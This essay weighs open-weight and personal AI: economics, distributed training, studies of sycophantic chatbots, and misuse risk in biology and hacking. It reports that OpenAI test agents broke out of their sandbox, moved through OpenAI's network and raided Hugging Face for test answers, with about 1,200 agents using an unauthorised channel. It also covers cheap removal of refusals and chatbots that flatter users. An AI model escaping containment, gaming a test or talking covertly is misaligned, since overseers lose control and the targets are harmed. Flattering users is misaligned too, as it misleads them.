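In July 2026, the month Moonshot released K3, Dean Ball warned that if open-weight models came to dominate, the state would end up providing AI. In March, he had called open weights an insurance policy. By July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. OpenAI stands to lose customers to open models, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to assume it's wrong.

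The economic argument for such a warning is simple. Suppose a company spends $500 million training a model, and 5 million subscribers pay $20 a month for it. That brings in $1.2 billion a year, which covers the cost of running the model and leaves plenty to train the next one. But if an equally good model is free to download, any company with servers can offer it for little more than the cost of running it, perhaps $8 a month. The first company then has to match that price, which leaves almost nothing to pay for training. If this happened across the whole industry, private investors would stop funding frontier models, and governments might be the only organisations with both the money and a reason to continue.

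Even if this succeeded, it would be awkward for advocates of personal AI. They want protection from a government that shapes what assistants say, but the government would choose the training data and post-training of the model that everyone downloaded.

They can reply that their argument doesn't require open models to dominate. Open models can serve as insurance if they are available and work when people need them, even if they don't replace closed models. So far, open models account for a large share of use on OpenRouter, but companies with closed models earn almost all the revenue. Ball's warning would become more pressing if open models caught up in ability, because people would have less reason to pay for closed ones.

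Chipmakers and cloud companies also gain when models are free, because they sell or rent out the hardware that runs them. Either could fund open models to increase demand, and Nvidia already releases some. But a company that sells processors has more reason to fund a model that needs 64 of them than one that runs on a laptop, and the laptop models are the ones individuals can own.

A government can provide an AI model without controlling it. Apertus is publicly funded, but critics can search its published records for political interference. It would be better still if several governments funded rival models, because citizens could compare them. None of this would help much in a country whose government banned foreign models and kept its own model's training data secret.

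I think many supporters would say the best reply is that a good enough model costs much less than one that matches the frontier. A model that can read laws and compare news reports doesn't have to be at the frontier, and a foundation or a group of universities could afford to train one. Old models also remain useful for longer if they can search for recent information. Ball's warning is much stronger for frontier models, which are also the models needed for the most demanding kinds of scrutiny and bargaining power.

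### Training on many people's machines

People could avoid both companies and states by training models together on their own computers, but the computers would have to exchange a lot of data. In ordinary training, thousands of processors in one building each work on different examples and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 32 bits each is 40 GB. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take almost an hour to send it, and training takes many thousands of steps.

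In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and start again from the result. With eight sites, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

The American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents. The sites exchanged changes to the model every 100 steps and compressed them from 32 bits to 8, so they sent 400 times less data. In March 2026, a group using a cryptocurrency network released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text.

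A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six calculations for each parameter and each token. For INTELLECT-1, trained on a trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²². For Covenant-72B it gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

Leading frontier models are thought to have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Homes contain that much computing power between them. If a good graphics card achieves 6 × 10¹³ useful calculations a second, about 53,000 cards could do 10²⁶ in a year, and far more gamers than that own one.

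Memory is the harder problem. With DiLoCo, each site needs a complete copy of the model, and a common way of training takes about 16 bytes per parameter because the computer stores the corrections and their recent history as well as the weights. That is 160 GB for INTELLECT-1 and more than 1 TB for Covenant-72B, so the contributors used data-centre processors. Researchers are trying to divide a single copy among many small machines, but those machines then have to exchange data constantly over the slow connections that DiLoCo was designed to use less. For now, people need expensive hardware to take part in distributed training, and a laptop isn't enough.

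Post-training may suit home computers better. In much of it, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good attempts, and a machine that only makes attempts needs just enough memory to run the model. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. Contributors' machines produced the attempts and sent them to a smaller group of machines that updated the weights. The company had to develop a way to check that strangers had run the right model, since anyone could have sent back forged or poisoned attempts. A community could use the same approach to give a model values and refusals of its own choosing. It would still need a base model, and INTELLECT-2 started from one of Alibaba's.

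## Whether a personal assistant would protect its owner's judgement

Even if good open models stay free and run on ordinary laptops, they protect only the people who choose to use them. An assistant controlled only by its owner may also tell that owner mostly what they want to hear. The best evidence on whether people will use an independent source of information comes from an experiment on internet censorship that didn't involve AI.

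### Free access in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, describe a trial with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get around China's internet censorship. Of the rest, they randomly gave two-thirds free access to one of the best such tools for 18 months. Setting it up took less than a minute, but only 55% of the students given only this access activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free video-streaming subscription activated it within a week.

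Students who kept using the tool spent more than an hour a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, YouTube and social media. They spent almost no time on blocked news sites, and fewer than 5% visited them regularly.

The economists also encouraged some of the students with free access to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites, which had little effect. Over the next two months they ran four quizzes, whose answers students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Among students who had activated the tool, reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week. The payments stopped in March 2016, but the students were still reading the site when the study ended in April 2017, and they read more in weeks when it covered a lot of censored news. At the end, 23% of the encouraged students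 paid to keep their access.

Reading foreign news taught these students more about censored events and lowered their trust in China's central government to about 21% below that of students who hadn't read it. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad, which puts little pressure on a government, but no more likely to report taking part in protests.

Fear doesn't seem to explain why so few students read foreign news without encouragement, since a few dollars changed their behaviour. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn. Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), "We need to tell people where to look." However, the students were an elite group, and the economists had already excluded those most interested in getting past the censors (22% of participants at the higher-ranked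 university). Demand among students as a whole was therefore higher than the 5% figure suggests.

News also spread between students, but slowly. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In the economists' simulation, censorship survived even if many more students got free access, but broke down if all students got both access and encouragement.

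An independent AI assistant has one advantage over a tool for reaching blocked websites. The students had to decide to visit a news site, whereas someone who uses an independent assistant for homework or recipes will also get an independent answer when a question touches on politics. But they have to make it their everyday assistant first, and few people have. ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower figures in Lrytas' *Istorinis lūžis dirbtinio intelekto rinkoje* (2026), and three assistants account for 89% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps. Ollama, which makes popular software for running open models, has 8.9 million developers using it by its own count in *all aboard open models* (2026), equivalent to less than 1% of ChatGPT's user count. Other programs do the same job, but some of Ollama's users may run models in its cloud instead of at home.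 There seems to be no public count of people who change an assistant's default settings.

### Assistants that flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models' responses with people's. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Seven of the 11 models were open-weight, so running a model at home doesn't by itself prevent sycophancy.

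In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Across the experiments, participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". But the researchers compared sycophantic chatbots with critical ones, so the results don't show how either compares with having no chatbot.

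Friends and relatives might correct a bad judgement, but a chatbot's flattery may make people less keen to consult them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. By the end, people with a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as those closest to them. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

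A sycophantic assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot gave people further examples as they guessed. When it gave random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the chatbot was GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to choose, only 5.9% did, yet people became more confident in their guesses.

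The mathematics shows how this can happen even to a careful reasoner. Suppose that someone thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that 10 possible sets fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. The person guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot picks an example to suit the guess, 8-10-12. If the person believes that the chatbot chose at random from all the sets that fit the true rule, the chance of seeing this one is 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. Bayes' rule then gives the narrow rule a probability of

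(1/10 × 1/2) ÷ (1/10 × 1/2 + 1/100 × 1/2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%.

The person has gone from 50% to 91% confident without learning anything, because the chatbot would have given an example of that kind whichever rule was true. A random example would have disproved the narrow rule nine times in ten. In the same way, a list of accurate facts could mislead someone who asks an assistant for evidence that a new tax is failing.

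The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked it over with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, their decisions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone, and they were more accurate on questions with a right answer. The likely reason is that the chatbot still mentioned things they hadn't thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the effect shrank, but people still didn't end up significantly further apart than those with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the results, 82% expected the chatbot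 to push people apart.

These results are compatible with Cheng's. Most people have little attachment to their first thoughts about an investment puzzle but are strongly attached to their side of a quarrel with a sister. Committed party members are probably just as attached to their political views. Most other people may hold their views on most issues more loosely, so even a flattering assistant could leave them better informed.

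### Whether the public would split

If millions of assistants each adapted to their owner's opinions, citizens might lose the shared facts they need to argue with one another. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* gives some support for this fear. In its three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations about politics with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased. The one-sided choice of facts hardened people's views, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable. An assistant could therefore be enjoyable to talk to without being selective about facts.

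However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in this research. The changes came from chatbots that researchers had told to agree or disagree. Models from different companies also give much the same answers to many questions, so for now, assistants seem more likely to make people's views more similar than to push them further apart.

AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot responded to the particular evidence each person found convincing, so tailoring can correct errors as well as reinforce them. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the conspiracy theory, and few people who believe one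 would set up their own assistant to do that.

Advocates of personal AI want assistants to remember more about their owners and owners to adjust them to their taste, but both probably increase the danger of a split. Advocates can fairly answer that shared beliefs aren't always worth protecting, because a population that relied on one steered assistant would agree about a great deal, including false things.

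### What it means to serve a user

User alignment is hard to define because a person's aims can conflict. Imagine a nurse who is worn out by the news and asks her assistant to hide anything that would upset her. Over the next month, her car's maker recalls it for faulty brakes, her hospital announces plans to close her ward, and a newspaper reports that a minister she voted for took a bribe.

If the assistant serves its owner's present wishes, it hides all three stories from her. Nobody has steered her, because she asked for this. But the minister benefits as much as if the government had ordered the assistant to suppress the story, and the owner may keep driving the car.

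Her considered wishes are what she would want if she understood the consequences and had time to think. She would certainly want to hear about the brakes, and almost certainly about the ward. It is harder to guess whether she would want to hear about the minister, so the assistant should ask. Before hiding anything, it could check whether she meant to include safety, work and politics. Each week it could also tell her how many stories it had held back and on what subjects. If she still wanted no politics until the summer, it would do as she asked.

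It can be hard to work out someone's considered wishes, even by asking them. In a survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said they valued understanding and praise much more from friends and family than from AI. But when another 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one rather than a neutral one or one that challenged them. It isn't obvious which result shows what people want on reflection, because the survey respondents weren't influenced by flattery, while the people who tried the chatbots knew from experience what they were choosing.

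Serving the nurse's interests means doing what is good for her, whether or not she would agree. An assistant that did this might show her all three stories on the grounds that citizens ought to know about corruption. But the company that trained the model, or a government that could give the company orders, would decide what is good for her. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before a model's release, and that developers should train models for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. These proposals are reasonable given the harm the researchers found. But a government with the power to define harmful advice could also decide that stories about bribery damage people's peace of mind and their trust in institutions, and the assistant would then hide the story about the minister again, this time without her having asked.

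User alignment should therefore mean serving a person's considered wishes, which the assistant learns by asking. To protect her interests, the assistant may ask again or warn her, but it should not overrule her in secret. This will let some people stay badly informed by choice. An exception for physical danger, such as the brakes, would be easy to defend as long as she could see it existed.

### Choice, settings and memory

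Supporters of personal AI blame flattery largely on how companies make money. Alex Komoroske argues in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that a company that depends on keeping people engaged will build assistants that tell them what they want to hear. Luke Drago, who co-wrote The Intelligence Curse, thinks companies serve their users better when those users pay them directly, as Apple's customers do, according to Stellar Moments' *The Intelligence Curse* (2026). Business models are probably part of the explanation, but subscribers also leave services they don't enjoy, and developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, which tend to favour agreement. There may be a limit to how much flattery people want, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and the researchers saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy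 in 54 other models.

Supporters also want people to have a choice of assistants. People sometimes switch for reasons other than better features. Lrytas reports that many deleted their ChatGPT accounts after OpenAI signed a contract with the US defence department in February 2026. Choice helps people who want an assistant that challenges them. But if people choose assistants that share their values, they may divide into political camps, each with its own assistant.

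The evidence is better for settings that users can inspect and change. In the number game, Batista and Griffiths told one version of the chatbot to give examples that contradicted the player's guess, and 14.1% of players found the rule, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary chatbot. A user could add a similar instruction to their assistant's settings, and it would apply to every conversation. Many hosted assistants accept such instructions, but only someone who runs the model themselves can be sure that no hidden instruction overrides theirs. People who never open the settings get the developer's defaults, so a local assistant that offered counterarguments by default would probably help more people than one that only allowed them.

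Komoroske also wants people to own their assistant's memory of them. Keeping that memory at home makes it harder for a company or government to use it to tailor propaganda, but the assistant can still use it to flatter its owner. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier conversations, and that much of the increase came from the step that selects what to remember. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user profiles often made models more agreeable too, though not GPT 5.1, so developers can apparently avoid the problem. If the memory is a file the owner can read and edit, they can also delete political details, such as which party they vote for, and keep practical ones, such as a nut allergy.

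## The objection that released models enable mass harm

Critics of open weights worry more about the harm an owner could do to other people than about flattering assistants, which mostly harm their owners. They argue that some capabilities could let a few people kill very large numbers of others or disable essential systems such as power grids. If a model with such a capability is open-weight, its maker can't monitor its use or withdraw it. A single release that helped somebody start a pandemic could outweigh all the useful ones.

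There is good evidence that makers lose control of the models they release. Open-weight models are usually trained to refuse some requests, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the refusals from a large Llama model with less than $200 of computing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models with their refusals removed. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through its maker's fine-tuning service, but the maker can shut down that service once it notices. It is harder to tell whether any model enables people to do mass harm, and how much one more release would add to that danger.

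### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that repeats a university textbook adds very little, even if its answers look alarming. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act if models became more capable.

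A rough calculation shows why people who agree about a model can still disagree about releasing it. Suppose that 10 groups a year try to cause a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a released model makes success 1.4 times as likely. The expected number of extra deaths is

10 × 1/10,000 × 0.4 × 10,000,000 = 4,000 a year.

If each group's chance was only 1 in 10 million to begin with, the same model adds 4 deaths a year. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because too few people have seriously tried to count.

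People can also disagree about what to compare a release with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well. gpt-oss therefore added little to what people could already do with open models, though it would have added a good deal if there had been none.

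If every maker compares its model's risk with that of the last one released, the total risk can grow without anyone being responsible for it. Suppose each new model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each increase looks small, but after twenty releases an attack is about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. A company deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably consider what that model adds, but a government setting rules for all models needs to consider their combined effect.

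Few developers of open models publish the tests that would answer either question. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose maker has reported retraining it for harmful uses before release to see how dangerous others could make it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open models. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none.

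### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, the technology industry argued publicly about these risks. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 235 corporate signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They included Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI.

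Much of the letter is about competition and customers' control over their own technology. On security, the signatories argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that when many teams can examine a model, they can find and fix more of its weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source software. Closed models, they add, can be breached, misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer can't control a released model and modified copies are hard to trace. But they think prohibition is the wrong response, and ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

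The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. A programmer who finds a flaw in public code can read and rewrite the faulty lines, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Open weights help auditors find dangerous abilities but do not help them remove those abilities from copies that people already have.

Amodei replied three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes any weights, since it could train its most dangerous model in secret. His next concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models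 with serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may pose a greater risk of these than closed ones, because their makers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open models wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei asked for three things instead: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against companies that train on closed models' outputs on an industrial scale to copy their abilities, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because those weapons threaten China too.

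He accepted much of the letter's argument about competition and customer control, but not its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects attackers to benefit more. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even if everything went well. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

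Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open models take customers from it. Its proposals on chips and copying would slow its Chinese competitors. Amodei answers that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, which "has never been my goal", and he opposed one. Among the signatories, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell or rent out hardware, and many of the start-ups build products on free models. Financial interest is a weaker explanation for OpenAI and Google, which earn their money mainly from closed models, though both also release open ones.

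The two sides disagree more than "no ban" suggests. If testers find that a closed model could help people hack power stations, its maker can still offer it with filters, monitoring and checks on who is using it. The maker of an open model cannot do this, so applying the same test to both would restrict open models much more. In the August 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that Anthropic praises open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Anthropic could then oppose releasing the best open models without ever having supported a ban on open models as a category.

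At least one developer of open models supports a stricter standard for them. Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, helped to write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework recommends a wider margin of safety for open releases because their makers can't correct a misjudgement afterwards.

Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that required proof of safety before release might block every frontier model, while one that required only that testers find no clear danger would probably let some dangerous models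 through.

### Evidence from biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks' access to a real laboratory. They had to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with no instructions and nobody to ask. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. In that respect the trial resembles using an open model with its safeguards removed.

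Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

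The results suggest that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but they are less reassuring about later ones. An analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND research institute found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. More accurate models could therefore help beginners more, unless the participants failed only because they lacked practical laboratory skill.

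Results from written tests are more worrying. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22% on average, beginners using AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. A model that directed its user step by step might close some of the gap between beginners using AI and models working alone, but answering a question about an experiment is still much easier than carrying one out.

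More recent work suggests that open models have much the same knowledge as frontier models. In an October 2026 RAND interview, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, Steph Guerra said that her team had found several open-weight models comparable to frontier models, with safeguards that were trivial to remove. She stressed that getting information is one small step, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Two months earlier, she had told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

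The people most likely to benefit from a released model may be researchers rather than beginners. A September 2026 report from Anthropic covers eight months of misuse that the company detected and stopped. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that the five biological cases all involved researchers, whose work could have had peaceful as well as military uses. Anthropic banned their accounts, which it could do only because it could see their conversations. It could not have seen them if the researchers had been running an open model.

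Monitoring doesn't catch everyone, though. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosives. Most of those are closed models, so an open model adds less risk than it would if closed models were secure.

Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the people who want to commit mass murder are seldom the ones with the expertise to do it with a disease. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, had money, trained scientists and the will to kill, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A group like that would gain far more from a model that gave patient, expert advice than most of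 the people who worry regulators would.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

AI's ability to hack computers is much better established. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind them, at roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so it was easier to attack than most real targets.

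Some open models lack safeguards from the start. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A few months later, Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework that recommends a wider margin of safety.

Attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect the whole system. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. But defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems before anyone attacks, and they can work with the source code, which attackers often don't have. The balance may differ greatly between a bank with a large security team and a rural hospital with one technician.

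### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and both sides of the argument about open weights cite the case. The attack came from inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters its public products use, to measure the most they could do.

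The test, called ExploitGym, was supposed to run in isolation, and the models could reach the outside world only through a program that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a joint inquiry by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised channel to communicate.

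Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most failed, as Fortune reports, and the agents only simulated the destructive commands they used on Hugging Face's cloud systems. But they could try so many approaches so quickly that a few successes were enough to reach some internal datasets and several passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models.

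According to a Fortune headline, Hugging Face used Chinese open-source AI "to fend off" the attack after American guardrails got in the way. Hugging Face's own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes a more limited role for that AI. The company's monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model, detected the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse the record of the attack with leading hosted models, but the safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the stolen passwords in the record had to leave the company.

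The open model helped Hugging Face understand the attack and find out which passwords the agents had touched, but the company doesn't say the model repelled the attack. This is still a real benefit, and it supports the letter's claim that defenders need capable models of their own. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in open models, was more careful and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

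OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. Such programmes could meet much of the need without open weights, but only for organisations that a company approved before the emergency. GLM-5.2 needs hardware costing roughly $250,000, so the case shows the value of open models to organisations more than to people with laptops.

The attack is weaker evidence against open weights than critics might hope. The models behind it were closed, and one was secret, so a ban on open models wouldn't have stopped it. It also illustrates the letter's point that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't see, as Hugging Face didn't know for several days whose models had attacked it.

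But the attack also showed what a highly capable model can do once its refusals are weakened, and anyone can weaken an open model's refusals. If open models remain six or seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol should appear in early 2027. OpenAI could shut down its prototype after the break-in, but nobody could shut down a model that people had already downloaded.

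### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might let individuals destroy civilisation, and nobody can put a ball back. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb with something like sand and a microwave oven. He hypothesised that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes in advance and at acting together.

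Such policing would have to be almost perfect. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people wanted to use the home-made bomb, there would be 8,000 of them, and police who stopped 99.9% would still miss eight.

Bostrom illustrates what might be enough with a "High-tech Panopticon", which The Intelligence Curse quotes at length. In it, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what each person is doing, and officers call or visit anyone who looks suspicious. Bostrom knew how badly a government could misuse this. He presented it as something a vulnerable world might need, without claiming that our world is vulnerable.

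Advocates of personal AI want to distribute it so that no government can watch and steer everyone, but the hypothesis suggests that this could have the opposite effect. If distributed AI made it easy to cause a catastrophe, frightened voters might demand a government that watches everyone, and AI has already made such surveillance much cheaper. A population could freely accept this surveillance and then be unable to reverse it.

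Advocates can reply that closed models create the same danger, because criminals can steal or trick them, and that the July attack didn't involve a released model. This is true, and it means that catastrophe depends less on open weights, but it doesn't make catastrophe less likely. A better reply is that people need to watch one another this closely only if an attack is both easy to carry out and hard to survive, and societies can make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

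### Defences first

Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a version of that reply. He proposed it in 2023 as an alternative both to developing every technology as fast as possible and to slowing everything down under central control. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. A technology passes his test if it makes people safer without giving anyone power over them, as vaccines, air filters and software that resists hacking clearly do.

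Drago and Laine adopt the idea because they fear that governments would centralise AI after a disaster, and they tell people who care about liberty to be the strongest supporters of defensive technology. They also want several layers of defence, because no single layer will work every time. If five layers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, about 3% of attempts get through.

For biology, they propose checking the identity of people who buy dangerous materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing sewage for spreading diseases, putting ultraviolet light in ventilation systems and developing vaccines faster. Most of these measures work whatever model an attacker used, and they rely on the fact that someone has to physically make a disease, which AI advice can't do. They also intrude on people far less than Bostrom's tags, since a company that screens DNA orders learns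 what its customers buy but doesn't have to listen to anyone's conversations.

Governments have begun to build some of these defences. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In August, RAND (2026) proposed nine layers of biological defence, but warned that some would take years to build and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. Open models with expert-level knowledge of virology will probably be common before these defences are complete.

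Some of RAND's nine layers also conflict with personal AI. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and another two detect misuse partly by monitoring how people use AI models. A model running on somebody's laptop is, by design, outside that monitoring. Advocates would have to do without those layers and strengthen the others, or accept limits on the information about viruses that open models contain. RAND's Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever be able to make safeguards that users can't remove.

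Defenders seem better placed in software, because a repair can be copied to a billion devices at almost no cost. Drago and Laine suggest using AI to rewrite old programs securely and to prove mathematically that important code does what it should. If closed models find a flaw months before open ones can, defenders have those months to repair it.

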